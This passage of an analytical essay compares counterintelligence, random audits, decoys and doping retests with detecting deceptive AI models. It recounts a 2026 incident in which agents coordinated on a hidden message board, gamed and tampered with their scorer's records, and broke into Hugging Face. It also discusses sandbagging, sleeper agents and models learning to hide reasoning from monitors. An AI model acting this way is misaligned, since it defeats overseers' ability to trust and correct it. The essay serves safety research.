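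If the 100 opponents instead follow one plan, and whatever exposes one exposes them all, the defender still catches two a month on average. But he typically catches nobody for years and then everybody at once. He tends to start learning sooner when there are more groups that can be exposed separately.

| How the 100 opponents are organised | Chance of a first exposure within a month | Within a year | Average wait |
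|---|---|---|---|
| 100 individuals | 87 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent | 1.2 months |
| 10 groups of 10 | 18 per cent | 91 per cent | 5.5 months |
| One group of 100 | 2 per cent | 22 per cent | 50 months |

The table assumes that a network of 100 is no more likely to slip than one person, which understates the network's risk. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of making a mistake that gave all the others away, the defender would again have an 87 per cent chance of a lesson in the first month, and with it he would catch everybody. Coordination therefore protects an opponent only if he can keep one agent's mistakes from exposing the others. Intelligence services try to do this by telling each agent very little.

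Lessons from independent opponents also transfer better from one to another. Cobalt Strike BEACON was the malware Mandiant saw most often for five years in a row, so a firm that learned to recognise it in one break-in was better prepared for unrelated groups that used it. A single planner who hears that defenders can recognise his tool can drop it everywhere at once. He can also remember how they responded and plan around it. Policy regret was designed for this situation.

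### Criminals and intelligence services

Criminals who use malware are close to being independent opponents, since nobody can order them all to abandon a tool on the same day, but they do cooperate. In 30 per cent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers got in through an earlier break-in, often by another group. Groups that specialise in breaking in used to sell their access on underground markets. Some now prepare it for a particular partner and install the partner's preferred tools during the break-in. This gives defenders less time, but a defender who catches the first group may also learn about its partner.

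An intelligence service can give such an order, as Moscow did after Philby's warning about Elizabeth Bentley. The people behind BRICKSTORM changed their files and addresses from victim to victim. Cyber spies generally stay hidden much longer than criminals.

### The Double-Cross system

Britain's Double-Cross system in the Second World War shows how much a single planner can hide when it controls all the other side's agents. MI5, the British security service, caught nearly all the agents Germany sent to Britain. It turned some of them into double agents, and others volunteered for the role. The Twenty Committee decided what the double agents could tell the Germans. J. C. Masterman, its chairman, later wrote that Britain had actively run and controlled the German espionage system in the country.

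A German officer who doubted one agent could compare his reports with another's, but the comparison was useless when the British had approved both. Suppose the officer thought that each of five agents had a 1 in 10 chance of being under British control. If those chances were independent, the chance that the British controlled all five would be 1 in 100,000. If the British controlled either all of them or none, it would be 1 in 10, and agreement among their reports would not lower it. Cuba similarly controlled the CIA's agents on the island.

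The double agent Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo, invented more than two dozen sub-agents whose reports appeared to support his own. A few days after the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, he told the Germans that the landing was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come. They trusted him enough to award him the Iron Cross. The British read much of the German intelligence service's radio traffic, so they could see which lies it believed and improve their deception by trial and error, while the Germans did not know they had mistakes to correct.

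Germany's coordination of its agents had helped the British take control of them. German intelligence put new agents in touch with earlier ones, some of whom already worked for MI5. In September 1940 a captured parachutist, Gösta Caroli, told his interrogators about a friend who was due to follow him. MI5 caught the friend, Wulf Schmidt, who then sent the Germans misleading reports until the end of the war.

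MI5 did miss at least one man. Jan Willem Ter Braak parachuted into England in late 1940 and lived there for several months until he ran out of money and shot himself in an air-raid shelter in Cambridge. MI5 learned about him only after somebody found his body.

### What breaks coordination

A plan that many people know is easy to betray. If 100 people know it and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away in a month, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If only three people know it, the chance is 3 per cent. In the spring of 1944 the Germans kidnapped Johnny Jebsen, one of their own intelligence officers, in Lisbon. He was secretly helping the British and knew that Dusko Popov, an important double agent, was deceiving the Germans. He apparently kept silent, but if he had talked, he could have ruined much of the British deception just before the Normandy landings. Florentino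 Aspillaga did betray Cuba's deception when he defected.

Agents also have to communicate, so one careless clerk can endanger a whole network. The Soviet cipher mistake behind Venona exposed many spies who had made no mistakes themselves. Rivalry between agencies can also break coordination, and it may be why the Russian military kept dealing with double agents whom Hanssen had exposed to the KGB.

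### Copies of one model

An AI company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. The copies have the same parameters, so they tend to act alike in similar circumstances. Two employees of an intelligence agency have no such connection. People disagree about whether this similarity among copies would help the defender or the AI.

Facing copies of one model helps the defender because he can learn about all of them by catching one. The FBI learned nothing about Hanssen's loyalty by arresting Ames, but a developer who sees one copy of a model steal a password has good reason to suspect the rest. He can examine the model in thousands of situations and withdraw every copy if he doesn't like what he sees.

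But the copies may all hide in the same way. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 copies. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of misbehaving, the chance that all would pass is about 4 in 100,000. But if every copy behaves well whenever it notices a particular clue that it is being tested, and the test contains that clue, they will all pass, and the developer learns little more than from testing one. Copies might even coordinate without communicating, because each could expect the others to reason as it does. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with aeroplanes, whose faults are random and unconnected.

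Both arguments are sound, and together they suggest that a developer should care more about the variety of tests than the number of copies tested. A shared disposition helps the developer only if he finds a situation that brings it out, as OpenAI did by accident in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can use a computer to do work, and meant each to work alone. Many agents got impossible tasks because the test included flaws that could not be used as intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research,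 an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task used a shared internal service to leave a request for help. Other agents found it and answered. About 1,200 agents eventually joined the message board that grew from this, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Most were looking for a way to fool the program that would score their work. Some thought Hugging Face might hold information about that program, and about 700 took part in breaking into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. They often recognised that this was outside their task. One explained its decision to carry on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

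OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its technical report says that agents began leaving one another notes during training in May, and that an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed it, and found that agents had gained administrator access. It fixed the flaw they had used and resumed testing on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day. Some staff therefore knew more than Astral Codex Ten's account of the June anomaly implies, but the importance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of the response.

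Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, but OpenAI also failed to identify what had gone wrong. It repaired the service but not the agents' tendency to seek one another out. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the model that led the attack. It found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased sharply and that training had rewarded some unauthorised communication, so a single cause had affected every copy.

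Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems. Within days it shut down the whole family that included the main model involved, and on 25 July it stopped work on models derived from that model. A counterintelligence service cannot remove every spy with the same disposition in one week.

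Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to hide from people, such as harmless-sounding descriptions on harmful files. The agents worked much harder to deceive the scoring program. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed interest in altering those records, because they wrongly believed that the program would check there for evidence of cheating. About 7 per cent succeeded in falsifying small parts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use, so the two accounts may refer to different logs. The investigators warned that they could have missed more skilful tampering.

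The incident is a poor guide to how well a coordinated opponent could hide, because the agents wrote out their reasoning and plans where investigators could read them. But it is good evidence about coordination. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. One agent refused because it considered the attack malicious. The investigators' search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the others, the chance of no report would have been about 6 in a million. The agents had no obvious way to report, so we can't infer that they would have kept quiet if they'd had one. Still, 1,200 people would probably have included a few informers.

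The agents' coordination had weaknesses that an intelligence officer would recognise. Agents ignored one another's requests to wait, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing important messages to guard against impostors. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and activity then fell sharply. The investigators could not establish why the agents stopped.

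The agents also lacked other weaknesses of human networks. Some gave up their own chance of completing their tasks so that the others could learn from the result, and the investigators saw no sign of free-riding. But most agents needed the same thing, a way to fool the scoring program, so no serious conflict of interest tested their cooperation.

The incident also shows how much shared dispositions depend on circumstances. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them work longer. A developer who tested the same model on short, solvable tasks could have run it thousands of times and seen almost none of this behaviour.

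In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. Astral Codex Ten quotes her expectation that within six months AI agents will probably be able to set up their own hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation would be much closer to the Double-Cross system than anything that happened in July.

### Would different models work together?

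Nicholas Decker hopes that AIs can monitor one another, which would work much better if different models didn't collude. In the Hugging Face attack, different models cooperated. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. In a separate test on 19 July, copies of another OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access, without needing to meet those agents or make any agreement with them.

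This is weak evidence about models from different companies, because OpenAI trained all three of these models. OpenAI also trains its models to work together in approved ways, and it thinks this encouraged them to do so in unapproved ways. However, Wijk and colleagues note that people have reported improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

Their own investigation was an unplanned test of AI monitoring. They had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading. When an agent had disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, the copy summarising the episode did not make the deception clear, and a second copy said that the first might have exaggerated the problem. The investigators found no case of a copy lying,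 but they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

A monitor that finds the same excuses convincing as the agent it is watching will miss the misconduct that the agent excuses, even if the two don't collude. Developers could measure this by giving several models the same records of staged misconduct, some by their own copies and some by other models. Using another company's model as the monitor would solve much of the problem if models were lenient only towards their own copies, but not if they were lenient towards other models too.

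### Which type will future AI systems resemble?

Developers currently have many cases to learn from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. In giving developers so many cases, AI agents resemble criminals more than spies, although these are only the cases that somebody noticed.

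Developers could learn more by separating agents completely and giving them a reason to coordinate. Cutting off communication would turn one opponent into many if the agents act alike only when they can exchange messages, but not if isolated copies keep choosing the same plan. The July records already contain a small sign of the second possibility. Two agents independently thought of setting up personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart, and agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic for a stranger to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models.

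It would also help to know how often agents inform on one another when they have an easy way to do it. Even a rate of 1 per cent would make a conspiracy of several hundred agents very risky, as long as their decisions were independent. Developers could check for independence by repeating the experiment with different tasks and models. If 1 per cent of agents report in every situation, large conspiracies will usually fail. But if all the agents report in 1 per cent of situations and none report in the others, the average rate is the same, and a conspiracy of a thousand agents is no more likely to be reported than a conspiracy of two.

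## Can defenders find the truth on purpose?

Defenders can't control when someone defects or a government falls, but they can check people at random, test their own guards, leave bait for intruders, or keep evidence until someone invents a better way to examine it.

### Random audits

Tax inspectors usually examine the returns they find suspicious, so their results are a poor guide to everyone else. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, therefore also audits a random sample of taxpayers, which included 105,167 people for the tax years 2006 to 2013. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors found people had failed to report 4.0 per cent of their income. The rate was 4 to 5 per cent for most of the population but 0.6 per cent among the 0.01 per cent with the highest incomes.

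The IRS's ordinary audits suggest that the people at the top were not so honest. Each year these reached about 17 per cent of the top group, and auditors asked them for an extra $967 million on average. Even if everybody else in the group had paid in full, it would have evaded at least 1.2 per cent of the tax it owed. The random audits put the figure below 0.05 per cent. (This comparison ranks people by the income they reported.)

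The random audits missed so much partly because auditors usually didn't check whether a business the taxpayer owned had reported its profits correctly. Such businesses supply up to half of the income at the very top. In a separate small programme, the IRS randomly audited S corporations, a kind of private company whose profits count as its owners' income, and found that about 20 per cent of net profits were unreported. That was five times what the individual audits had found in private businesses of this type.

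Auditors did no better with foreign bank accounts. From 2009 the IRS let people disclose hidden accounts and pay penalties without facing prosecution. Of those who did, 98 had previously been through a random audit that covered their reporting of foreign accounts. The auditors had flagged fewer than 5 of them.

Guyton and colleagues suggest that rich people hide income better because hiding has a fixed cost. Suppose a shell company costs $50,000 to set up and saves 25 cents in tax on every dollar hidden. It pays for itself only if the owner hides more than $200,000. The IRS also audits the rich more often, which gives them more reason to pay for concealment.

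They stress that the audit procedures of those years were at fault, not random audits as such. Random sampling removes the bias in who gets checked, but auditors can still measure only the evasion their checks can find. In learning theory, too, a costly inspection makes a hopeless game learnable only if it reveals the truth.

Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019), in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, found a similar gap in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. They matched official wealth records to tax amnesty data and to client lists leaked from HSBC's Swiss bank and the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. They estimate that the richest 0.01 per cent of households evade about 25 per cent of their taxes, whereas random audits found less than 5 per cent at every level of wealth. That top group owned about half of the wealth in the Swiss leak and the amnesty data, and the researchers assumed that it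 owned the same share of all Scandinavians' offshore wealth. If HSBC's clients were unusually rich, the estimate is too high, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of five to close the gap.

### Planted weapons

The US Department of Homeland Security sends undercover testers through airport checkpoints with fake bombs and other weapons. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests, according to officials briefed on the results. If the tests were independent, 70 are enough to show that the detection rate for those items was very unlikely to exceed about 12 per cent.

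Tests can also show which step failed. In one test, an alarm went off and screeners stopped the tester, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The search failed, so a better alarm would not have helped.

It is harder to tell whether screening has improved. When ABC's Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source whether the new failure rate was 80 per cent, they were told they were "in the ballpark". Fortune (2017) called this an improvement. Screeners may have become about four times as good at finding weapons, or the new tests may have been easier. The department's Inspector General, Roth (2016), told the Senate that his office had run eight rounds of covert tests since 2004 but that he could discuss the results only in general terms. His successors would need to repeat some old tests to measure progress and add new ones to check that screeners hadn't merely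 learned the old tricks.

The tests measure the detection rate only for weapons hidden the way the testers hide them. A passenger who has forgotten a pistol in his bag is easier to catch than a trained tester, and a terrorist who has thought of a new hiding place may be harder to catch.

### Decoys

In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, discovered an intruder using its system to search for military secrets. The intruder never stayed connected long enough for telephone engineers to trace him, so Stoll filled a directory with documents about a missile-defence project he had invented. The intruder spent so long copying them that engineers traced the call to Hanover, in West Germany, where his group was selling what it stole to the KGB. Later a man in Pittsburgh wrote to the laboratory asking for more documents. Since the project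 didn't exist, he could have learned of it only from the stolen files.

Security teams now plant decoy passwords, documents and whole computers, often called honeypots. Honest employees have no reason to touch them, so decoys produce few false positives. The test imagined earlier for a million employees accused about 10,000 innocent people to find 8 of 10 spies. If only one loyal employee in 100,000 opened a decoy file by accident, and 5 of the 10 spies opened it, the same agency would have 15 people to investigate, 5 of them spies.

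A decoy works only on an opponent who goes looking for things. Hanssen might have opened a false file about a mole hunt, because he searched the FBI's computers for signs that anyone suspected him. Aldrich Ames could betray the CIA's sources without looking for anything, because he knew about them from his job. An intruder who has heard of decoys may also avoid whatever looks too attractive. He loses some opportunities that way, but when nobody touches the decoy, the defender can't tell whether the intruder is being careful or isn't there.

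### Samples kept for later

Olympic officials freeze athletes' samples and retest them when laboratories have better methods. The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports that laboratories retested 2,727 samples from those Games. The retests found 73 doping violations, and the International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals. Most of the cases depended on a test, unavailable in 2012, that finds traces of steroids long after an athlete has taken them. For Beijing 2008, the German Sport University Cologne's *IOC - Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012* lists 1,053 retested samples and 65 cases by August 2017.

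About 6 per cent of the retested Beijing samples and 3 per cent of the London ones led to a case. This doesn't show that doping halved, because officials picked the London samples by risk, based on sport, country and any intelligence they had. They also retested more than twice as many as from Beijing, so they probably reached further into the low-risk samples. We also can't work out from these results how many athletes were doping in total. Retesting even a few hundred stored samples chosen at random would have given a better estimate but caught fewer cheats.

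Retests of samples from Rio 2016 had produced ten positives by January 2026, according to the International Testing Agency (2026), and an eleventh followed in March. One came from Aurimas Didzbalis, a Lithuanian weightlifter who won bronze. He had also tested positive before the 2012 Games and at the 2017 world championships (Associated Press, *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests from 2016 Rio*, 2026), but his Rio sample passed in 2016.

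Stored evidence is especially hard on the person hiding, because he has to beat tests that nobody has invented yet. Officials can now retest an athlete's sample for up to ten years, which also sets a deadline for the answer. For samples from the Rio Games, the International Testing Agency (2023) planned to start with athletes who were still competing, so that the results would come before the Paris Games.

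But a sample contains only what was in the athlete's body that day, and it has to be protected from tampering. An investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency found that Russian officials had swapped dirty samples for clean ones at the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi. Even better tests developed later could not find a drug in those clean samples.

AI developers can store evidence more easily than sports officials. They can keep every version of a model and records of what it did, and rerun old versions in new situations. As in sport, this works only if the model could not tamper with the records.

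### Counting what is on neither list

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many opponents have escaped notice by comparing two lists. Suppose a foreign archive names 40 spies, the security service had already caught 10, and 4 spies are on both lists. The archive names 4 of the 10 spies the service caught, or 40 per cent. If it also names 40 per cent of those the service missed, then there were 100 spies in total, and the service caught 10 per cent of them. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many in the next catch have marks.

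With so few names in common, chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 2 would have given 200, and an overlap of 7 would have given 57. Cover names can also distort the estimate. If the archive lists a captured spy under a name that nobody has connected with him, the overlap looks too small and the estimate is too high.

The estimate is too low if the same spies tend to appear on both lists. Suppose there are 100 spies, 50 careless and 50 careful. The archive names 32 of the careless ones and 8 of the careful ones, and the service has caught 8 careless and 2 careful ones. The lists are as long as before, but we expect an overlap of about 5.4 instead of 4, which gives an estimate of about 74 spies.

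The method misses every spy who can't appear on either list. Suppose there were another 100 spies whose names the foreign service never wrote down and whom the security service had no means of catching. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 200.

The IRS's offshore cases have both problems. Auditors flagged fewer than 5 of 98 people who later disclosed hidden accounts, which suggests a detection rate of at most about 4 per cent. But anyone the auditors caught had no hidden account left to disclose, so the later list leaves out some of their successes. Guyton and colleagues checked this by looking at the whole random sample. Auditors had found offshore evasion in it far less often than the lists of disclosers implied.

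The lists were far from complete. One covered 31,752 people who first reported accounts in tax havens between 2009 and 2011. Guyton and colleagues estimate that these people's accounts held about 12 per cent of the wealth Americans had been concealing abroad. The owners of the rest may have been better at hiding it, or just less afraid.

### Giving a model a secret

An AI developer can create ground truth by training a model to have a secret and asking other people to find it. Researchers call this an auditing game. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective and then to conceal it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means getting a good score in training without doing what the trainers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found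 it.

Anthropic got only four attempts from its four teams, because a team that knows the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can play the same game repeatedly. The investigator succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when the researchers ran many copies at once and pooled their findings. These figures may be too high, because the researchers also used the game to develop the investigator.

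The UK's AI Security Institute made the game harder by including honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might make them look like sandbaggers. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. It judged one of the five correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and the ability to train the models, it judged two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

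Five models are too few for a reliable detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia in discussions of foreign policy. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which gave the model many openings of ordinary text to continue without the usual conversation format, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

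Another tool got a model to write the user's next message instead of its own. One model, which secretly gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to test how the model treated Anthropic staff. Other tools made the results worse, including one that pushed models towards honesty. The models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

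The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers planted the secret. They trained some models on invented documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then taught each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and the weaker method, and 22.2 per cent with the hardest, which were trained on conversations and the stronger method. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

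Researchers have since studied other kinds of secrets and other ways of finding them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a January 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, examined models trained to sabotage the company openly. In April 2026 the blog added a method for training models to report behaviours they have picked up in earlier training. The method worked on models that had learned those behaviours in very different ways.

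### Secrets that nobody planted

A planted secret, like a fake bomb at an airport, tests only for the kinds of concealment its maker could imagine. IRS auditors had a similar problem when they looked for ordinary kinds of evasion and missed unusual ones.

Researchers don't know whether planted secrets are easier or harder to find than those a model might develop by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted ones may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so it may be harder to catch than one that became deceptive by accident. But they add that a model with its own reasons to hide might adapt to the auditors' methods. The 58 per cent success rate in *AuditBench* could therefore overstate or understate how often investigators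 would find real hidden goals. Every model in that test also had a secret, which made the investigator's job easier than in a real audit, where there may be nothing to find.

Separate teams could help narrow the gap by planting secrets with methods that the people building the auditing tools have never seen. If a tool found 80 per cent of secrets planted in familiar ways but only 30 per cent of those planted in new ways, developers should expect it to do badly on secrets that nobody planted. Researchers shouldn't choose all of the new methods for being easy to repeat 56 times.

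Instead of planting a secret in a model, researchers could train it with a scoring system that rewards cheating and punishes visible signs of it, and let the model work out what to hide. They would know roughly what to look for but not what the model had learned, so their imagination would limit the test less. But the auditors would sometimes find nothing, and nobody could be certain whether they had missed something.

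The most realistic test would use serious faults that developers discovered only after release. Whenever a developer finds one, it could give a stored copy of the model to auditors who haven't heard about the fault, mixed with models that don't appear to have it. OpenAI could do this with the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, as long as the auditors didn't know which model they had. The share of these faults that the auditors found would be their detection rate for real misbehaviour, though not for misbehaviour that has never come to light.

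Two audit teams could also examine the same model separately and compare their lists of faults. If one found 20, the other found 15 and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, of which the teams had found 25. The estimate would be unreliable if both teams used the same tools, since they would tend to miss the same faults. A third team using different methods could check it. If that team found many faults that the others had missed, the true total would be well above 30.

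## Does correcting deception remove it or hide it?

When auditors find signs that a model is deceptive, its developers can discard it and train another, or keep training it until the signs disappear. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models a company trains are deceptive, and that a detector flags 80 per cent of those and none of the honest ones. It flags 16 models and misses 4. If the company replaces flagged models until none remain, it ends up with 4 deceptive models for every 80 honest ones, or about 5 per cent. If it instead trains the 16 until the detector stops flagging them, they may become honest. But if they only learn to get past the detector, 20 of the 100 models are still deceptive and the detector flags none of them.

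The training could also work on only some of the flagged models. If it made 12 of the 16 honest, 8 per cent of the company's models would be deceptive. To match discarding, it would have to work on about 95 per cent of the flagged models, because a replacement that passes the test has about a 95 per cent chance of being honest. Discarding also takes fairly little extra training, since the company has to train only about 119 models to get 100 that pass.

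### Why judging differs from training

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) makes the same argument with more pessimistic assumptions. Nine in ten of the developers' training ideas produce a misaligned AI. Their test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones, but a small change would let a failing misaligned model pass. If the developers try ideas at random and discard every model that fails, the first model to pass has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, because out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass. If they instead penalise failure during training, the chance is probably about 10 per cent, the same as with no test.

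He illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and whoever manages it almost certainly speaks French. The other uses the same test but announces the sentence and the prize on a poster, so the first person to claim the money may have looked up the answer.

Human opponents deliberately prepare to avoid detection. Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's files to see whether anyone suspected him. A malware author can test his program against the antivirus products his victims use before he releases it. If a product catches 99 per cent of new malicious programs, an author who tries 100 unrelated versions still has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one it misses. Such testing may be one reason malware classifiers go out of date.

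A counterintelligence service that identifies a mole dismisses or prosecutes him. Training a flagged model against the detector is uncomfortably close to showing the mole the evidence against him and keeping him on once he stops producing any. This is so even if the model plans nothing, because training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the penalty, and getting past the detector may take a smaller adjustment than becoming honest.

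### When training might still be worth it

MacDermott concedes that judging models achieves little if the test is poor or, as with Bowman's checks, if good models are very rare. A commenter added that the training ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard and no idea works, and an even chance that it is easier and 20 per cent of ideas work. On average 10 per cent of ideas still work, but the first model to pass MacDermott's test has only a 35 per cent chance of being aligned, because in the hard case every model that passes is misaligned.

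*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that training on a test can be worthwhile if the increase in aligned models outweighs the damage to the test. If training made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, developers would do better than the 50 per cent they get by discarding models that fail it. Such an increase is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour and its values have not yet settled. The reply doesn't show that training has this effect in practice.

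*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* treats a schemer that the monitor cannot detect as worse than one it can, since developers can guard against the visible one. In its opening example, 80 of 100 models are honest, 16 are visible schemers and 4 are hidden schemers. If training removes the visible schemers and doesn't change the ratio of honest models to hidden schemers, the chance of ending up with a hidden schemer rises from 4 to 4.8 per cent. To keep that chance from rising, training must raise the ratio from 20 to at least 24. If 60 models were visible schemers, 36 honest and 4 hidden schemers, the ratio would have to rise from 9 to at least 24. So the more models a monitor flags, the more cautious developers should be about training against it.

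Developers can't avoid the problem entirely. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who points out that all training uses some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. A measure is of little use for testing once developers have trained on it. The post concludes that they should choose which measures to train on and keep the rest for testing.

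### How judging turns into training

A company that only discards models can still end up selecting for concealment. Suppose the company in the opening example builds each generation from the models that passed the last test, and that the descendants of a deceptive model are deceptive in the same way, so they pass too. Suppose that in every generation 2 per cent of the honest models turn deceptive, and the detector catches 80 per cent of these new cases. After the first round of testing, about 5 per cent of the remaining models are deceptive. Ten generations later nearly 10 per cent are, although the detector flags only about 1.5 per cent of models in each generation.

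Developers could avoid much of this by training every model from scratch, but they would probably still reuse the data and methods that produced models that passed. Reusing them would carry information from the test into the next model, though more slowly than a penalty would.

Developers can also train against a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. In about 8 per cent of the training episodes of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, the scoring process could see the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic had meant to keep out of training. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had already been affected by a smaller error. Redwood Research estimates that inspecting 100 random examples of what the scoring process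 received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8 per cent of examples were faulty, the chance that all 100 would look fine is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 example in 10,000, so the same check would almost certainly have missed it.

Keeping the reasoning away from the scorer may not be enough either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model trained only on its final answers can still learn to make its reasoning look safe, because the habit of producing safe-looking answers spreads to the reasoning before them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, companies avoid training written reasoning to "look nice".

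### What happened when researchers tried

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. In some cases, training designed to provoke and remove the bad behaviour made the models better at recognising their trigger. Because the researchers had planted the deception, the study shows that correction can fail to remove it, but not how often models become deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

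In OpenAI's 2025 study, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, a model learning to write programs sometimes cheated on its own by making the tests pass without writing a program that worked. OpenAI used a second model to read its written reasoning and penalise plans to cheat. The first model kept cheating but stopped making it obvious in its reasoning.

A commenter quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* thinks the set-up made this outcome likely because the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so hiding the plan may have been easier than giving it up. The post also describes an experiment that supports his view, in which Anthropic trained a model to plant hidden flaws in code while one or two monitors watched for them. Against a single monitor, the model learned to use its reasoning to avoid being caught. When one monitor checked the finished code and another also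 checked the reasoning, the model could no longer use its reasoning to improve. Several different monitors may therefore be much harder to fool than one, though Anthropic was testing whether a model could learn to deceive, not whether training could stop one that already did.

The most informative experiments used a lie detector. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples. Each has instructions to a model that contain an awkward fact, a user's question about it, one truthful answer and one lie. In one example, the instructions say that an app has recommended unsuitable material to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Because the lies contradict the instructions, the researchers could count them whether or not the detector flagged them.

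The detector, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity, selected which answers an expert would check. Simulated non-experts judged the rest and preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73 per cent of the time, so the training rewarded lies that got past the detector. In some set-ups the trained model lied in more than 85 per cent of its answers. But it became honest if the detector was accurate enough, or if the researchers tightly limited how far training could move it from the original model. A method that learns from a fixed set of answers, instead of letting the model try out its own, kept lies below 25 per cent with realistic detectors.

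The turning point for accuracy was between 70 and 80 per cent of lies caught. The detector in the opening example would be near that boundary, so a small error in estimating its accuracy could lead to a wrong prediction about whether training against it would make a model honest or evasive.

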